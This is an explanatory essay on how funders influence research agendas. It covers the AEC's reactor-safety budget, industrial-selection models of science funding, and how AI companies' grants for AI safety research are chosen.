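In 1954, Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The AEC also funded research on reactor safety, so it had no need to approach a sponsor. The best account of what followed is *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). Walker was a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work. He had full access to its records and control over his conclusions.

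The commercial reactors of the 1960s were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. If a large pipe breaks, the water can escape and the fuel can melt, even after the reactor shuts down. The AEC had relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactive material. By 1966 its advisers recognised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might breach the building. Safety then depended much more on emergency systems that would flood the core with water, but nobody had tested these under real accident conditions.

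The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts, reviewed reactor designs and told the AEC which safety questions remained open. It was the nearest equivalent to the NIH's committees of outside scientists, but no panel scored proposals for this research. In February 1968 the committee repeated its call for a "vigorous" programme on core melting and emergency cooling, but it had no budget to carry out its advice.

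Milton Shaw, who ran the division that developed new reactors, controlled the budget. His main task was the fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted it quickly. When the White House budget office refused to allow large increases in safety spending, Shaw gave breeder safety a growing share. The AEC's spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety funding rose from $5.2 million in the 1969 financial year to $7 million in 1970.

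Breeders also needed safety research, so the choice was partly between two kinds of it. But utilities were building light-water reactors, and dozens of these were waiting for licences. The AEC's regulatory staff had to rely on Shaw's division for the test results they needed to judge them. The division ignored the staff's appeals for a study of designs that could withstand a meltdown, and did not always tell them what projects would cost or when the work would finish. Walker doubts that even strong protests from the regulators would have changed Shaw's allocation, because the commissioners agreed with it.

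The largest project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho where researchers would deliberately break a pipe to see whether the emergency cooling worked. In 1967 the contractor expected to begin tests with nuclear fuel in May 1971. By early 1970 Shaw's division expected the main nuclear tests in late 1974. The first took place in December 1978, according to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety. By then, many of the reactors the tests were meant to inform had been running for years.

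Researchers in Idaho got an early warning from smaller experiments in late 1970. They heated a model core with electricity, let its cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of at least two, so the water had fewer other ways to reach the core. But engineers had not predicted the result, which cast doubt on their methods for predicting how real systems would behave.

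At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another team studied the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the tubes shatter, the core can collapse and water may no longer circulate through it. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive at temperatures below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. The Oak Ridge researchers found that the metal became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950.

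Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulators' review of these findings, then found that little capacity remained to follow them up, and asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" The Idaho contractor expected to lay off eight of the twelve researchers who supported LOFT unless it got more money. It had also taken apart the model used in the failed experiments to build a better one, and had no money to reassemble it.

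### What the laboratory scientists said

The AEC tried to keep the results inside the agency and at first did not tell its congressional committee. Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and on 26 May 1971 the Washington Post put the story on its front page. Less than a month later, before finishing its own review of the evidence, the AEC issued interim rules, including a limit of 2,300 degrees for the fuel tubes during an accident.

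William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff were not sure the temperature limit in the rules would keep the tubes from becoming brittle in all conditions. They were also unsure how the rules would ensure that the core kept its shape. Cottrell thought "the wide gaps in our knowledge" made definitive rules impossible for the time being. That December the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II reactor, near New York, said it did not have enough information to grant one.

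The AEC held public hearings on the rules from January 1972 to July 1973. The sessions took 135 days and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Researchers from Oak Ridge and Idaho testified to doubts like Cottrell's, and opponents could question witnesses at length. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff member who disagreed with its position.

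Many of the laboratory scientists' doubts concerned how much the available tests could reveal about the cooling systems. Not all of them agreed with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, that the systems were likely to fail. The criticism of the tests was more awkward for Shaw's division, which had decided how many there would be. Articles in the magazine *Science* went further. Their allegations, as summarised in *Seventies*, include claims that the division diverted money from light-water safety to speed up the breeder and forbade safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly.

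The final rules, issued in December 1973, made small but important changes to the interim ones. Dixy Lee Ray, who became AEC chair that year, took light-water safety research away from Shaw and pushed for a large increase in its budget.

### The managers' defence

Walker's history includes several good arguments for Shaw and the commissioners. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were straining the federal budget, and in 1967 the White House told agencies to cut spending by 10%. Budget officials asked why safety research should grow when the AEC was already licensing reactors that it considered safe. The AEC defended the research and expected the cost of light-water work to fall within a few years, once LOFT and other large projects were complete.

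Money was only one cause of LOFT's delays, and Walker suggests it may not have been the main one. In 1967 the AEC changed the project's purpose from observing an accident to testing emergency cooling. This was a sensible response to the new safety problem, but the redesign nearly halted construction for two years. Shaw also complained repeatedly that the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project poorly. Phillips objected to Shaw's strict quality standards for a reactor that researchers intended to damage. Shaw replied that a faulty part could ruin an expensive experiment.

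The technical judgement behind the programme also looks fairly sound in retrospect. Walker concludes that the cooling problems eventually proved solvable, and LOFT's later tests helped show that the calculations regulators required had safety margins built in. But the managers could not have known this in 1970, because the tests that would have shown it were late. The lack of money also hurt smaller projects directly, and laboratories suspended or ended some of their tests. The main criticism of Shaw is therefore that he had too little reason to treat unanswered safety questions as urgent. Anyone else with orders to deliver a breeder might have made the same choices.

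Congress removed that conflict in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and received its own research office, while a separate energy agency took over reactor development. Regulators who needed a cooling test no longer had to persuade the person building the breeder to pay for it. The dispute over cooling helped to discredit the AEC, but the laboratory scientists were not the only cause of the split. Congress and the White House had been considering plans to break up the AEC before the hearings began, partly because they wanted a single agency for energy.

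### How outsiders found out, and which rules were missing

Journalists brought all three cases to public attention. Their stories had large effects because someone with legal or administrative power then demanded more information. Congressional staff obtained the NFL's emails, Collins could order NIH employees to explain themselves, and opponents of nuclear power could question AEC witnesses in public. In the AEC's case, the researchers also talked. A similar intervention that produced no leak, or that involved a less prominent sponsor than the NFL, could easily have stayed unknown, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such interventions happen.

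The NIH already had a rule against what the NFL did. Its policy manual barred donors from peer review and from exerting "real or potential influence" on grant decisions. But the NIH had no way to make the league pay once reviewers had chosen someone the league disliked. The House Democrats recommended clearer guidance for donors, a process for handling complaints and amended agreements that spelled out each party's role. Those changes might have discouraged the league from lobbying, but none of them would have secured the $16.3 million. Requiring the league to hand over the whole sum before the competition, with no right to take it back, would have done more to secure the money.

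That requirement would not have fixed the alcohol trial, where the companies were willing to pay. The people who raised the money needed to be separate from the people who planned the competition, and staff needed to keep a public record of what they told the companies. Reviewers who saw that record could at least have asked why the trial was better suited to finding a benefit than a cancer risk. At the AEC, neither measure would have helped much, because Shaw was dividing up public money within his authority. The regulators needed a safety budget that he could not spend on something else, and they got one only when Congress abolished the agency.

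In the years Li studied, the NIH's institutes rarely departed from the order of the reviewers' scores, but this protection against late changes may be weakening. In June 2026, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) objected to a rule proposed by the Trump administration that would give political leaders the final say over discretionary grants. Under that rule, a sponsor in the NFL's position could take its complaint about a scientist to a political appointee with the authority to refuse the grant.

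## How funding shifts a field without pressure on any researcher

In industrial selection, the funder finds researchers whose existing methods suit it and pays them to do more of the same work. This puts no pressure on anyone, unlike the cases where the NFL objected to one scientist and the alcohol companies met the people planning the trial.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) presents a computer model in which every scientist is honest and ignores who is paying, yet the field still tends to reach the company's preferred answer. Holman and Bruner wanted to get past an old dispute in which critics suspect company-funded scientists of bias and the scientists reply that they trained at the same universities as everyone else.

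### Heart drugs that killed patients

Their historical case concerns drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some arrhythmias worse and thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs mainly by whether those patients died.

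Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. Measuring this took days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies mostly funded the quicker studies. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present their views.

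During the early 1980s, arrhythmia suppression became the standard measure, even among researchers with no company funding. The funded researchers published a great deal and went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA advisory panels. In 1989, a large randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and sharply increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

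Holman and Bruner argue that corruption was not the main cause. Morganroth had used the same measure in 1978, before he worked with the companies, so their money had not changed his mind. Many company-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

The case doesn't fit the theory exactly. Companies funded Winkle until he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, then cancelled his contracts. Colleagues who heard about this could have taken it as a warning, as young researchers at Berkeley could have after Chapela lost his tenure bid. Quick studies were also cheaper for everyone, so the measure might have spread without the companies' help. A simulation can remove these complications because its designers decide what the company does and how the researchers respond.

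### How the model works

Holman and Bruner adapted a model that Kevin Zollman published in 2010. In their version, 20 researchers choose between giving patients no drug, which succeeds for 50% of them, and giving a drug, which succeeds for 45%. The researchers do not know these rates. In each round, every researcher tries the option they believe is better on between 50 and 100 patients. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. They do this with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

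Holman and Bruner added differences in method. Each researcher's method has its own success rate for each option, which the program draws from a bell curve centred on the true rate. Someone who counts a steadier heartbeat as a success might record the drug as working for 52% of patients when the true rate is 45%. The wider the curve, the more the researchers' methods differ.

They also added turnover. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer takes the place. The newcomer starts with random beliefs and a random level of output but copies the method of someone already in the field, as a student might learn from a supervisor. Productive researchers are more likely to be the model for newcomers:

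chance of copying a researcher = that researcher's trials ÷ everyone's trials

In the main simulations, the company funds any researcher whose method shows the drug succeeding in more than 48% of patients, three percentage points above the true rate. A funded researcher runs either 20 or 100 extra trials per round. The money doesn't change the researcher's method or how they weigh evidence, but the extra trials immediately give colleagues more favourable data and later make newcomers more likely to copy that researcher's method. Unlike the tobacco executives who picked projects for special review, the company doesn't have to judge proposals.

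Even without a company, the researchers were less likely to settle on the better option, no drug, when their methods varied more, because some methods made the drug look better. Company money lowered the chances further, and it lowered them more when it paid for 100 extra trials than for 20. If everyone used the same method, the company could not select researchers by method, and its money did not bias the field. These patterns generally held whether the researchers were in touch with many colleagues or a few.

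The simulations show that selection alone can mislead a field, but not how often it does. They may also exaggerate how long a mistake would last, because the simulated researchers never notice that their method is misleading and test only the option they prefer. Once they all prefer the drug, nobody collects data on patients who go without it, whereas real cardiologists did eventually compare patients with and without the drug.

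The model concerns which answer a field reaches, but the same process can also cause drift in which questions it asks. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), another modelling study, notes that scientists also differ in the questions they pursue, and that a company can fund research on the convenient questions without anyone using a bad method. The company can then publicise the favourable results, including those of scientists it never paid. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies. For instance, a company could draw attention away from a product's design by supporting honest research on how people's own behaviour contributes to the product's harms.

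### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical field has 20 research groups studying whether a company's product is harmful. Ten use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and the other ten use a method that finds it in 20%. At first, each group does one study. The company then pays the second ten to do three studies each. As researchers retire, newcomers copy the productive groups, until only five groups use the first method and 15 use the second, all funded by the company.

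| Stage | Studies using the first method | Studies using the second method | Studies that find harm | Share that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 10 | 10 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Company funds the second method | 10 | 30 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Newcomers copy the productive groups | 5 | 45 | 12 of 50 | 24% |

The number of studies that find harm rises from eight to 12, but their share of the literature falls from 40% to 24%, even though nobody has cheated or suppressed a study.

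The shift also reinforces itself if newcomers model their work on existing studies. When the company starts paying, 30 of the 40 studies use the second method, so a newcomer who picks a study at random to imitate has a 75% chance of picking one that uses it. By the last stage, the chance is 90%.

Either method in the example could be the right one. If the second were more accurate, the company's money would have improved the literature, but the company would have funded the second method either way. Instead of counting studies, a careful reviewer could notice that the two methods' results still differ as much as before and ask why. That becomes harder once the last five groups using the first method retire and nobody produces new results with it.

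### Why independent money can make things worse

A possible remedy is for a public agency to fund researchers as well. Holman and Bruner added such an agency, which they call the NSF, to the model and found that the result depended on how it chose which researchers to fund.

Under the first policy, the agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. This is a crude version of how many funders reward a strong publication record. But the company's money has raised some researchers' output. A researcher who can run 60 trials alone would miss the threshold, while an equally able colleague with 20 extra trials from the company would reach 80 and get public money too. Researchers' own output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so about half would qualify without company money and about 90% with it. In the simulations, this policy made the field less reliable.

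Under the second policy, the agency ignores company-funded trials when it assesses a researcher's record. Both of these researchers would then miss the threshold, and about half of each group would qualify. This policy made the field significantly more reliable. The results of the company's trials still count as evidence about the drug, but researchers cannot use them to win public grants.

Something similar to the first policy may have happened with the heart drugs, since many of the company-funded researchers also held NIH grants. The usual safeguards would not have helped much. Holman and Bruner discuss guidelines that recommend protecting whistle-blowers, guaranteeing the freedom to publish and seeking money from several sources. These measures protect the integrity of individual researchers, but here there was "no whistle to be blown", because the companies had chosen among methods that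 scientists could honestly defend.

The second policy would be hard to carry out. Holman and Bruner expect opposition to any rule that ignores part of a scientist's work. An agency would also need to know which work companies had paid for, and researchers' disclosures are often unreliable.

### When the company has to learn whom to fund

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, found a more basic weakness in Holman and Bruner's model. In the model, the company knows from the start how favourable each researcher's method is. No real company could know this, and this knowledge might explain why the model's company succeeds so easily.

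In their model, the company learns by trial and error. One hundred scientists test a true hypothesis that is bad for the company. On average, a scientist's study supports the hypothesis 55% of the time, but the rate varies between scientists. The company keeps a running estimate of how rewarding it is to fund each scientist. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again if their study favours the company, and less likely if it doesn't. Because the company learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund, it chooses at random half the time.

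After each of 400 rounds, every scientist adds the new results to what they already believed. In simplified form:

confidence in the hypothesis = (initial support + new studies in favour) ÷ (all initial evidence + all new studies)

A scientist accepts the hypothesis if this comes to more than half.

When the company was the only funder, it often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth despite its ignorance, and it could lead them to the opposite conclusion when their methods varied widely. Variety matters because it increases the share of scientists who are more likely than not to produce the result the company wants. If scientists' rates are normally distributed, that share is less than 1% with a standard deviation of two percentage points and about 31% with a standard deviation of ten.

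This complicates a common argument in the philosophy of science that a field with many different approaches is better at exposing its own errors. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto do not reject that argument, but they warn that a company can exploit the variety. Making everyone use one method would be a poor solution, since that method might be wrong.

They then added a second funder that picked scientists at random. When it was the only funder, every scientist in the simulations they plotted over time eventually accepted the true hypothesis. When it worked alongside the company, scientists took longer to agree and sometimes never did, but the company needed a more varied field to make them reject the true hypothesis. They suggest that public funders consider awarding some grants by lottery, usually after reviewers have removed the weak proposals.

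Only funded scientists do research in this model, so a company that is the sole funder controls all the new evidence. Its success is therefore less surprising than it first appears, and the simulations with two funders are closer to most real fields. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not test a merit-based funder, so their results don't show that a lottery would beat one. A real lottery could also bring back the problem it is meant to solve. If reviewers judge applicants by their publication records before the draw, company-funded researchers will be more likely to get into it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto ask for more modelling before any funder commits to a lottery.

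Their results offer a possible explanation for a puzzle in medicine. Reviews that combine many studies find that company-sponsored research favours the sponsor more often than independent research does, yet is at least as well conducted by the usual measures. Selective funding could produce both findings, but so could other practices that quality checks often miss, such as comparing a new drug with an unsuitable dose of an old one.

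### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Both models assume that scientists keep their methods regardless of what gets funded. But scientists can change direction, and in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how much money it takes to persuade them. He studied the NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for a stated subject. Scientists don't have to respond to these requests, because they can also send proposals on almost any health topic to the NIH's open competitions.

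The calls come mainly from Congress and NIH staff. Members of Congress regularly use the annual spending bills to request research on particular diseases, often after patient groups lobby them. NIH staff look for what they call "portfolio gaps", subjects on which the agency has no active grants. The staff often broaden what Congress asks for. After the Zika outbreak, Congress requested research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call on dangerous germs.

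Myers used the National Library of Medicine's method for finding related articles to score how closely each call matched each scientist's earlier publications. Two texts score highly if they share many topics, especially rare ones. Across 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the average chance that the scientist applied was about one in 1,800. In simplified form, the model is:

chance of applying = a × (similarity to earlier work) + b × (money available) + c × (expected number of competitors) + adjustments for the scientist and the call

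Comparing a with b shows how much extra money makes up for a loss of similarity.

The similarity between a call and a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the results, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. To get scientists to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding. The abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. This figure refers to expected funding, which combines grant size with the chance of winning, so better odds could replace some of the money.

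One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be closer to that work than most scientists' next projects are to their last, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about as close as the average next project. By this estimate, the NIH would have to quadruple the expected funding for the DNA vaccine to make the scientists as willing to work on it as on the dengue trial.

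These findings suggest that scientists do not abandon their subjects whenever a sponsor offers a grant. They also help explain why a company would prefer selection, since paying people to do more of their existing work costs much less than paying them to change subjects. But the findings provide little evidence about newcomers, who matter most in Holman and Bruner's model. A doctoral student has no long publication record to leave behind, and may enter a funded subject simply by joining the laboratory that has a vacancy.

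A public funder that wants to fill a gap faces the same high price. If hardly anyone studies how underwater noise affects whales, a single funding call will attract few experienced people. Myers's working paper, quoted in a summary by the advocacy group ACSH, concluded that "much larger, sustained levels of investments" would probably be needed for lasting change. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites later studies which also suggest that targeted money moves researchers only temporarily. Its own results suggest that work outside a team's usual area may have less impact, and it supports an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a subject is to fund people who already work on it. For a neglected question about safety or rights, that would mean funding the few existing specialists before they leave the field.

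In the published paper, Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

Scientists may also respond more strongly to losing funding than to being offered more. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines American researchers who had worked with colleagues in China. As tensions between the two countries grew, these researchers had more trouble winning grants and became more likely to change topics. Those who stayed on their old topics lost more federal funding than comparable scientists without such ties, while those who switched did not. Some of the difference may reflect who was able to switch, since a researcher with a second speciality can do so more easily. Even so, a funder that already pays for much of a field may be able to redirect researchers for less money than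 Myers's figures suggest.

### What 36 studies found

Alice Fabbri, then at the University of Sydney, and colleagues reviewed the evidence from real industries in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018). They searched for studies in any field on how company money affects the choice of research questions, excluding those only about methods or results, and found 36.

Nineteen studies compared research topics across sponsors and showed that companies tend to favour questions about products, processes or activities that can be sold. The University of Sydney (2018) described this pattern as common to many fields. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded drug trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. None of those comparisons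 would show whether a competitor's drug works better.

Seven studies used internal company documents to describe how companies tried to reshape whole fields by funding topics that supported their legal and policy positions. These studies give the best evidence of intent, but they depend on companies being forced to release their files, which has happened to few companies outside the tobacco industry.

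The remaining ten studies relied on surveys and interviews. Researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities. But a researcher whom a company funded because of an existing interest could truthfully say that the money had not changed their priorities, even if it had helped to change the field.

Fabbri and colleagues concluded that companies can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health. They recommended fuller disclosure, strict rules for dealings between research institutes and companies, and more independent funding. If Holman and Bruner are right, independent funding would help only when the agency awarding it did not reward researchers for output that companies had paid for.

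The 19 comparisons of topics are cross-sectional, so they record who funded what but do not follow the same researchers over time. Like any count of grants by topic, they cannot separate researchers who changed subject for the money from those who already worked on it. They also cannot show whether a company freed public money for other questions by paying for studies that a government would otherwise have funded. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing what each researcher worked on before the grant and how independent funders responded. Holman and Bruner looked at earlier work in this way when they compared Morganroth's papers from 1978 and 1986.

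This may partly explain why reviewers describe the evidence so differently. Barbour, Rousseau and colleagues, who examined policies against funding bias, say studies have consistently shown that industry money biases agenda setting. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports disagreement, but about academic agendas as a whole. Sponsored projects could easily differ from others without changing the rest of the field.

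*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that earlier studies counted only direct links to companies, such as sponsorship, and so could miss influence on researchers who had no such links. By the mid-1980s, cardiologists without company money were also judging heart drugs by how well they suppressed arrhythmias. A comparison of sponsored and independent studies then might have found little difference, because the companies' preferred method had already spread to both.

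## How AI companies' grants for safety research are chosen

Few organisations fund AI safety research, so an AI company that pays for some of it could influence which methods become standard, as drug companies did in research on irregular heartbeats. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million in 2024 on technical projects on oversight and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). That figure comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. A British government programme partly funded by AI companies has since awarded about three times as much.

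AI companies have chosen the recipients of some, but not all, of their safety research grants. The table starts with the programme in which the company had the least say and ends with two in which the company chose the recipients itself.

| Programme | Who pays | Who writes the topics | Who scores | Who decides | What companies supply besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (2019) | National Science Foundation and Amazon, about half each | The foundation, in a call issued with Amazon | Outside experts chosen by the foundation | The foundation | Optional advice, software, computing and internships |
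| Alignment Project (2025) | Governments, charities, investors, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, with an advisory board | Institute staff, then a separate expert panel; funders may add their own scores | A selection board | Computing from Amazon and Anthropic |
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | The companies' association set the focus; the fund issued the calls | Unnamed reviewers | Not specified; an outside manager ran the fund until 2025, the association since | Experts for the advisory committee |
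| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Contact with its researchers |
| AI and mental health (2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's own experts | OpenAI | – |

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon invited proposals on fairness in AI. They offered up to $7.6 million, half of it from Amazon, and each planned to spend $10 million over three years, according to Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. Amazon had a direct interest in the subject, since two researchers had recently found that its facial recognition software, Rekognition, was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon disputed their methods and said they had not tested a newer version.

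In its call for proposals, the NSF (2019) barred Amazon from taking part in the review, observing it or receiving the proposals. Amazon would learn only totals, such as how many proposals had arrived and how many had received each rating. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reports that Henry Kautz, an NSF official, confirmed that the NSF alone chose the winners.

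The money was less well protected. Amazon paid its share through its own contract or gift agreement with each winner, so it knew who had won before it signed. Critics quoted in VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* noted that the company could also review the budget and negotiate terms before signing. The NFL was in a similar position when it objected to Robert Stern's study, though there is no sign that Amazon refused to fund any winner.

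Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected to the partnership in the journal *Nature*. He argued that organisations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society" (AIwire, *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*, 2019). He wanted governments to spend more on independent research instead of hoping that industry would fill the gap without corrupting the process.

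The NSF replied that such partnerships bring practical problems to university researchers and help turn their results into products. It repeated that Amazon would not select proposals and that the results would be open. Amazon's researchers could advise a project only if the people running it agreed.

Even if Amazon did not pick the winners, its joint call for proposals with the NSF favoured some subjects over others. The NSF wrote in the call that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", much as DARPA hoped that its ethical benchmarks would help people accept autonomous weapons. The NSF also expected a computer scientist to lead each project and required "computational innovation". A sociologist who wanted to ask whether the police should use facial recognition at all would have struggled to qualify. However, the NSF also invited methods for detecting bias in systems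 already in operation, which could have embarrassed Amazon. It is unclear how much of the call Amazon drafted.

Joint funding may also have affected who applied. Nicholas Weber, who studies research funding at the University of Washington, warned that researchers who refuse company money to avoid a conflict of interest would not apply to a federal programme that otherwise suited them. Some of these would be the people most willing to test Amazon's products, and they would not apply even if Amazon were kept out of the review. Weber told VentureBeat that the company should "just give money to the National Science Foundation".

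Amazon received a free licence to use the results, as did the government. Amazon also hosted one of the two meetings each project had to attend every year. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's, was still pleased with the programme, which he called the first to focus explicitly on fairness in AI.

### The UK's Alignment Project

In Britain, a government body wrote the list of research topics, and companies joined a large group of funders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies risks from advanced AI, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included Amazon, Anthropic, charities, investors and other public bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard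 AI development*.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its own staff, whom it calls research sponsors, read the short first applications and judged whether each was relevant, feasible, innovative, likely to lead to practical results and within the team's abilities. They then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

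A separate panel of experts assessed the finished proposals, because the sponsors might have favoured projects they had helped to write. A board then made the final decisions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) calls it a selection board, and the "moderation board" in the institute's announcement of the results appears to be the same body.

Companies could still influence the choice of projects at the scoring stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants that each funder "may review and score" proposals by its own criteria. Separate criteria are practical, since an investor wants a business that can grow and a research charity may not be able to fund one. But they also allowed an AI company to mark down a project it disliked, at least when deciding where its own money went. When the institute announced the winners, it did not say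 whether Amazon or Anthropic had scored any proposals.

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the existing selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that could receive funding. The dates support this. Full proposals were due in October 2025 and decisions in November, and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. It would have had to be involved months earlier to affect the topics or the scores. However, a company that joins this late has the advantage of being able to find out what kind of projects it will be paying for before it commits.

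### Looking for company influence on the government's agenda

The institute organised its research priorities by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. Projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them.

Companies had some access to the people who set this agenda. UK AISI said a board of seven advisers would "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. One adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, was already on OpenAI's board of directors when the project began, months before OpenAI contributed. The other five include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety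 non-profit.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists of research problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Redwood Research. When the institute judged whether a project would lead to practical results, it considered how well the research fitted "industry or regulatory needs".

This is fairly weak evidence of company influence. The lists were optional reading, and the institute accepted good proposals on subjects outside its own priorities. Some of the winning projects are also far from an AI company's usual work. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will use the theory of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of current methods. If companies had steered the programme towards their immediate needs,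 it would probably have funded fewer projects like these.

Some advisers who don't work for the companies also have an interest in the results. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for an AI system designed to be safe from the start. The institute says it took conflicts of interest into account when assessing proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio scored this one.

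Companies may gain more influence by supplying computing power than through the advisory board. Amazon and Anthropic agreed to supply it for the funded projects, according to Transformer, and the institute offers credits for cloud computing and for using companies' models. This support lets academics run experiments they could not otherwise afford. It also makes studying a company's models cheaper if that company offers credits, so some researchers may choose experiments that use those models.

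Applicants also asked whether they would need permission to publish. The institute said any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder, and that investor-backed projects might have to protect commercial information. Researchers own what they invent but must give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it.

The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, which would have been the first with OpenAI involved from the start. But by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

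### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

Companies had more control over the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an association they had founded that year. They and several philanthropists, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, committed more than $10 million. The companies had recently promised the White House they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the association saw the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

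The Frontier Model Forum chose the main subject of its AI Safety Fund before anyone could apply. According to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the money would mostly support new ways of evaluating AI models and of red teaming them, which means probing a model for harmful abilities as an attacker might. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, would run the fund with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of awarding grants. The Forum did not specify how many seats the companies would have or whether the committee would see individual proposals.

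In its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition. It paid them to develop tests of what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the grants were only for research on models that companies had already deployed. This restriction was practical because outsiders can easily access public models, but it meant researchers could not use the money to study a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful, or one that a company used only internally.

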